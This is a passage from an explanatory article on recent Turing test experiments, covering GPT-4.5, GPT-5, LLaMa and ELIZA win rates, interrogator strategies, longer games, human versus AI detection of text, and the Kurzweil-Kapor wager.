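These results don't show that a jailbreak or a nonsense message causes more accurate verdicts. Jones and Bergen note that the people who tried them may have been better interrogators. The choice of strategy may also have depended on the opponent. Someone talking to ELIZA might have typed nonsense because its replies were already odd, and interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine whatever strategy they used. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign strategies to interrogators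 at random and compare their accuracy against the same machine.

### Why the undergraduates did better

Prolific workers were more likely to ask about emotions or to invite the witness to say something taboo, while undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions. Jones and Bergen found that undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions can't explain the whole difference in accuracy between the groups. The gap was widest for logic and maths and for current events.

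Participants' age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots do not explain it well either, because none of these had a consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups. Shared knowledge of campus life remains a possible explanation.

A Finnish experiment gives some reason to doubt that shared culture does much to protect interrogators from being fooled. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the Finnish language and setting would make imitation harder for a model. In 36 games, interrogators finished with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and three undecided, and the model met the criterion for passing set in advance. But the sample is small, and with the undecided games left out, the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%. National culture is also much better documented online than local details such as the best place for lunch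 on one campus, so the result may not apply to questions about those.

### The questions Turing imagined

Turing's sample questions were more demanding than most of those in the experiment. His interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess problem. Turing also compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that reveals whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it. Most of the 2025 games were closer to "friendly conversation" than to "aggressive probing", terms used by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Rapaport cites.

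In most of these games, nobody tried to ask about anything far beyond everyday life. Turing's rules allow this, because he let interrogators ask what they liked, but it limits what the win rate covers. Turing valued the question-and-answer format because it could reach almost any field of human activity. GPT-4.5 could pass as human when answering the questions that ordinary people chose to ask, which is weaker evidence of how it would do on other questions.

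However, more demanding questions might not have exposed GPT-4.5. The witness in Turing's example declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, and then pauses for about 30 seconds before getting the sum wrong. Marcus (2017), in *Am I Human?*, described deliberate arithmetic mistakes as part of the contest Turing envisioned. The persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 a similar excuse, since a 19-year-old with limited knowledge can refuse to write a sonnet or get a sum wrong without seeming less human.

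## Longer tests, other benchmarks and better judges

In their third study, Jones and Bergen gave interrogators 15 minutes per game instead of five, which should make the test harder. They recruited a new group through Prolific, kept 205 people after exclusions, and analysed 396 games. Unlike in the five-minute studies, interrogators could not stop early. Everyone played four rounds instead of eight, two as the interrogator and two as the human witness.

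The median game had 44 messages, 22 in each conversation, compared with eight in a typical five-minute conversation. So interrogators saw about 11 replies from each witness instead of four.

### The results at 15 minutes

GPT-5 replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5 and used the same persona prompt, which Jones and Bergen had selected before GPT-5 came out. LLaMa used the persona prompt again, and ELIZA was again the manipulation check. The counts below are Jones and Bergen's, and the intervals use the same Wilson method as the earlier table.

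| Machine witness | Wins at 15 minutes | Win rate | 95% interval | Win rate at 5 minutes (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona prompt | 89 of 150 | 59.3% | 51.3–66.9% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 84 of 151 | 55.6% | 47.7–63.3% | 64.7% |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 16.8% | 10.6–25.6% | 27.4% |

GPT-5 scored above 50%, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.023, or 0.05 after correcting for testing several hypotheses). LLaMa's score was not significantly different from 50%. The interval around it makes a true win rate much below 48% unlikely, so 15 minutes gave these interrogators at most a slight advantage over LLaMa.

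Nobody knows how GPT-4.5 would have done in the longer test. GPT-5 scored 59%, compared with GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers at five minutes, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p is about 0.003). But the model and the time limit both changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, which played on Prolific at both lengths with the same persona. It won 90 of 139 games at five minutes and 84 of 151 at fifteen, a drop of nine percentage points. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the drop could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of two.

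ELIZA's score also fell, by 11 points, which is not significant on its own either. The two falls together have a p-value of about 0.03. However, Jones and Bergen did not plan or report this comparison, and it treats every game as independent, so it is only weak evidence that Prolific interrogators did somewhat better in the longer games. If GPT-4.5's score had also fallen by ten points, it would still have won about 65% of the time.

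A fall in the 15-minute games could have causes other than the extra time, because those games took place later, with different people who may have had different expectations of AI. In the five-minute games, interrogators facing LLaMa were more accurate when the game lasted longer (p = 0.01), but game length and accuracy were not significantly related across all the machines. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. A direct test of the effect of time would randomly assign people to short or long games in the same experiment.

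Jones and Bergen conclude that their original findings were not an artifact of time pressure. That seems right for Prolific workers, but Jones and Bergen did not repeat the longer test with undergraduates, who had been the better interrogators and had judged LLaMa to be human 45% of the time in the five-minute test.

### GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit

The result most often set against the GPT-4.5 result comes from an older study at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Temtsin and colleagues let interrogators talk for as long as they liked to a human and to GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin. Of 37 interrogators, 36 (97%) identified the machine, while only 16 of 37 (43%) identified the man in the man-imitates-woman game that served as the benchmark.

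The researchers ran the games in person. Each interrogator sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness, after practising on a dummy chatbot. To end the game, the interrogator put a sticky note reading "computer" or "human" on each laptop and left the room. Games with the machine averaged about 14 minutes and games with the man about 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

Temtsin and colleagues write that they reached a different conclusion from Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party studies "by not limiting the game duration". Their experiment can't show that removing the limit made the difference, because they had no comparison group with a short limit. The format, participants and prompt also differed from those in the earlier studies.

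Their prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the same university, but to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors. This character was very different from the terse, slangy one that Jones and Bergen selected. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, as if thinking and typing. A language model can't delay its replies just by being prompted to, so unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies may have revealed that they came from a machine.

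Interrogators also don't seem to need long to identify a model of that generation as an AI when it lacks a convincing persona. In the five-minute studies, they identified GPT-4o, which had no persona, in 98 of 125 games (78%).

Temtsin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their own data that predicted correct verdicts from the type and length of the game, and length made no significant difference (p = 0.17). This doesn't prove that length is irrelevant, because only one interrogator was wrong about the machine, which left almost no variation for length to explain. Interrogators also chose when to stop, and those with a hard decision probably took longer.

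Temtsin and colleagues recommend a time limit of 14 to 23 minutes for future tests that use the 50% line. The limit in Jones and Bergen's third study falls just inside that range, so the study meets a standard their critics had already published. But the range is based on how long people took to judge GPT-4-Turbo, and they might need more time to judge a more convincing machine.

Jones and Bergen also cite a three-party test of ChatGPT-4 by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Giunti objected that the test's ten trials were too few to settle whether the model fails. Guessing would produce nine or more correct verdicts out of ten only about 1% of the time, so the interrogators could probably tell the machine from the human. But ten trials give a very rough estimate of the win rate, and the test covered only one older model with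 one set of instructions.

### Do knowledge and practice help?

Marcus's doubt about trained judges is harder to test with the existing data. In the 15-minute tests, as in the shorter studies, neither participants' knowledge of language models nor their use of chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 two-party study on a public website, however, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting AI.

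Participants in the later studies had little chance to improve with practice. They questioned at most four pairs of witnesses and never learned whether they had been right, whereas visitors to the website could play as often as they wanted. Returning players may also have been unusually keen or skilled, so the 2023 result doesn't prove that practice helps. In the five-minute study, accuracy was significantly related to the number of games completed among the Prolific workers, but not among the undergraduates.

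Participants rated their own knowledge of AI, and a sample of psychology students and online workers is unlikely to include many specialists. We can conclude that ordinary differences in familiarity with AI don't help much, but not how well a researcher who looks for weaknesses in language models every day would do.

The kind of expertise probably matters. In 1972, physicians read transcripts of conversations and tried to tell whether the patient was a human or PARRY, a program that imitated a person with paranoia. They found it difficult, according to Temtsin and colleagues. Medical training may not help much against a program whose strange replies fit the illness it is imitating. Non-experts can do very well when the machine is easy to spot. The Canterbury interrogators were right 97% of the time, although the researchers had excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

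### Missing clues and missed clues

An interrogator may fail because the machine's text contains nothing that distinguishes it from a human's, in which case no judge could do better than guess, or because the interrogator misses clues that are there. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Qiwei Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and they designed an experiment to tell them apart.

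The researchers used the Strange Stories test, in which short stories about situations such as deception, irony and misunderstanding are each followed by a question about what a character meant or thought. People and GPT models wrote answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones so that a mistake about the story couldn't reveal the source. A judge then read one human answer and one AI answer to the same question. Some judges had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. More than 3,800 people took part, each making a single judgment, and the researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same judging task.

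Zhao and colleagues measured performance with sensitivity, written *d′*. It separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one response, such as always choosing the first answer. A hit is saying "first" when the target came first, and a false alarm is saying "first" when it came second. Then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge who guesses has a *d′* of zero, and a negative value means that the judge is wrong more often than right.

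| Judge and material | Told to find the human's answer | Told to find the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 against humans | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 against humans | −1.11 | 0.79 |
| People judging GPT-5 against humans | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 against humans | 2.01 | 2.09 |

For a judge with no preference for either position, scores of 0.27 and 0.77 correspond to about 55% and 65% correct. GPT-5's scores correspond to roughly 85% or more. People therefore struggled with GPT-5's answers even though the answers contained many clues. A simple statistical model using 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy.

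People made mistakes partly because they relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than human ones, and people still gave weight to length when judging GPT-5, whose answers did not differ in length from human ones. They made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which would have helped them tell the answers apart. Frequent chatbot users did better when asked to find GPT-5's answer, and they gave more weight to the right features. They did no better than others when asked to find the human's answer, which is how Jones and Bergen framed the task for their interrogators.

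These figures don't apply directly to a Turing test. The judges read finished answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, and nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person. The persona prompt given to GPT-4.5 was designed to change punctuation, one of the clues that exposed GPT-5.

The distinction does apply to the 2025 result. Interrogators noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans but misread it, which in Zhao and colleagues' terms is a failure of readout. A judge who knew what to look for could in principle have done much better. LLaMa's win rate was close to 50%, so either explanation is possible in its case.

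### Stricter proposals

Jones and Bergen suggest harder versions for future work: tests of an hour or more, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Rewards would address the complaint by Rahimov and colleagues that nobody in the experiment had a financial reason to be right.

Others have wanted the test to require more than conversation. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered $25,000 to a program that convinced half the jury it was human, and $100,000 to one that passed a version of the "Total Turing Test", in which the machine needs a robot body. The organisers added the body requirement because some chatbots were getting better at the conversation game without showing any real capacity for thought. A language model without a body would fail this test however well it wrote, so the test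 has little bearing on whether GPT-4.5 passed the conversational one.

### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

The best-known stricter test of conversation comes from a 2002 bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, on terms set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

A committee of three, one member representing each side and one neutral, appoints three judges and three human opponents. The judges need no particular expertise, but they must not know the human opponents personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and all three humans by text message for two hours each, so a single trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials. The humans must try to respond as humanly as possible, and every candidate may adopt a persona with an invented life story.

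To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

| | Five-minute studies | 15-minute study | Kurzweil-Kapor wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning time | Up to 5 minutes, shared between two witnesses | 15 minutes, shared between two witnesses | Two hours with each of four candidates |
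| Judges | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | Prolific workers | Three people of the committee's choice |
| Human opponents | Other participants | Other participants | Three people of the committee's choice |
| Judge's task | Choose which of two is human | Choose which of two is human | Label each candidate human or machine, then rank all four |
| Pass mark | Win rate not significantly below 50% | Win rate not significantly below 50% | Two of three judges, plus the ranking |
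| Verdicts on the top-scoring machine | 254 (GPT-4.5) | 150 (GPT-5) | Three per trial, in at least three trials |

The biggest difference is length. At the pace of the 15-minute games, two hours would produce about 176 messages with each candidate, and probably more, because the judge would be typing to only one at a time. With that much time, a judge could return to earlier answers, check whether the details of an invented life agreed, and work through the sort of questions Turing imagined. The committee would also choose the people taking part, who might take more trouble than students earning course credit. Winning 59% of 15-minute games is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-5 would have done under these rules.

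The wager is less demanding in one respect, because a judge doesn't have to name exactly one machine. A trusting judge could call all four candidates human and count as fooled. The ranking partly makes up for this.

With only three judges, luck would also play a large part. Suppose a computer was truly indistinguishable from the people, and judges labelled any candidate human 70% of the time, roughly the rate for real people in the two-party studies. At least two of three independent judges would label the computer human in 78% of trials, and it would pass the ranking only somewhat more than half the time. The rules don't state how the committee should combine the results of several trials. Jones and Bergen's experiments, with hundreds of verdicts, measure a win rate far more precisely, though under conditions much easier for the machine.

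The bet appears to be unsettled. Barnett (2020) posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, about whether a computer would pass under the bet's terms. The question was still open in October 2025, seven months after the GPT-4.5 result, and forecasters then put the chance at 85%. They evidently expected Kurzweil to win but did not think GPT-4.5 had already met the terms.
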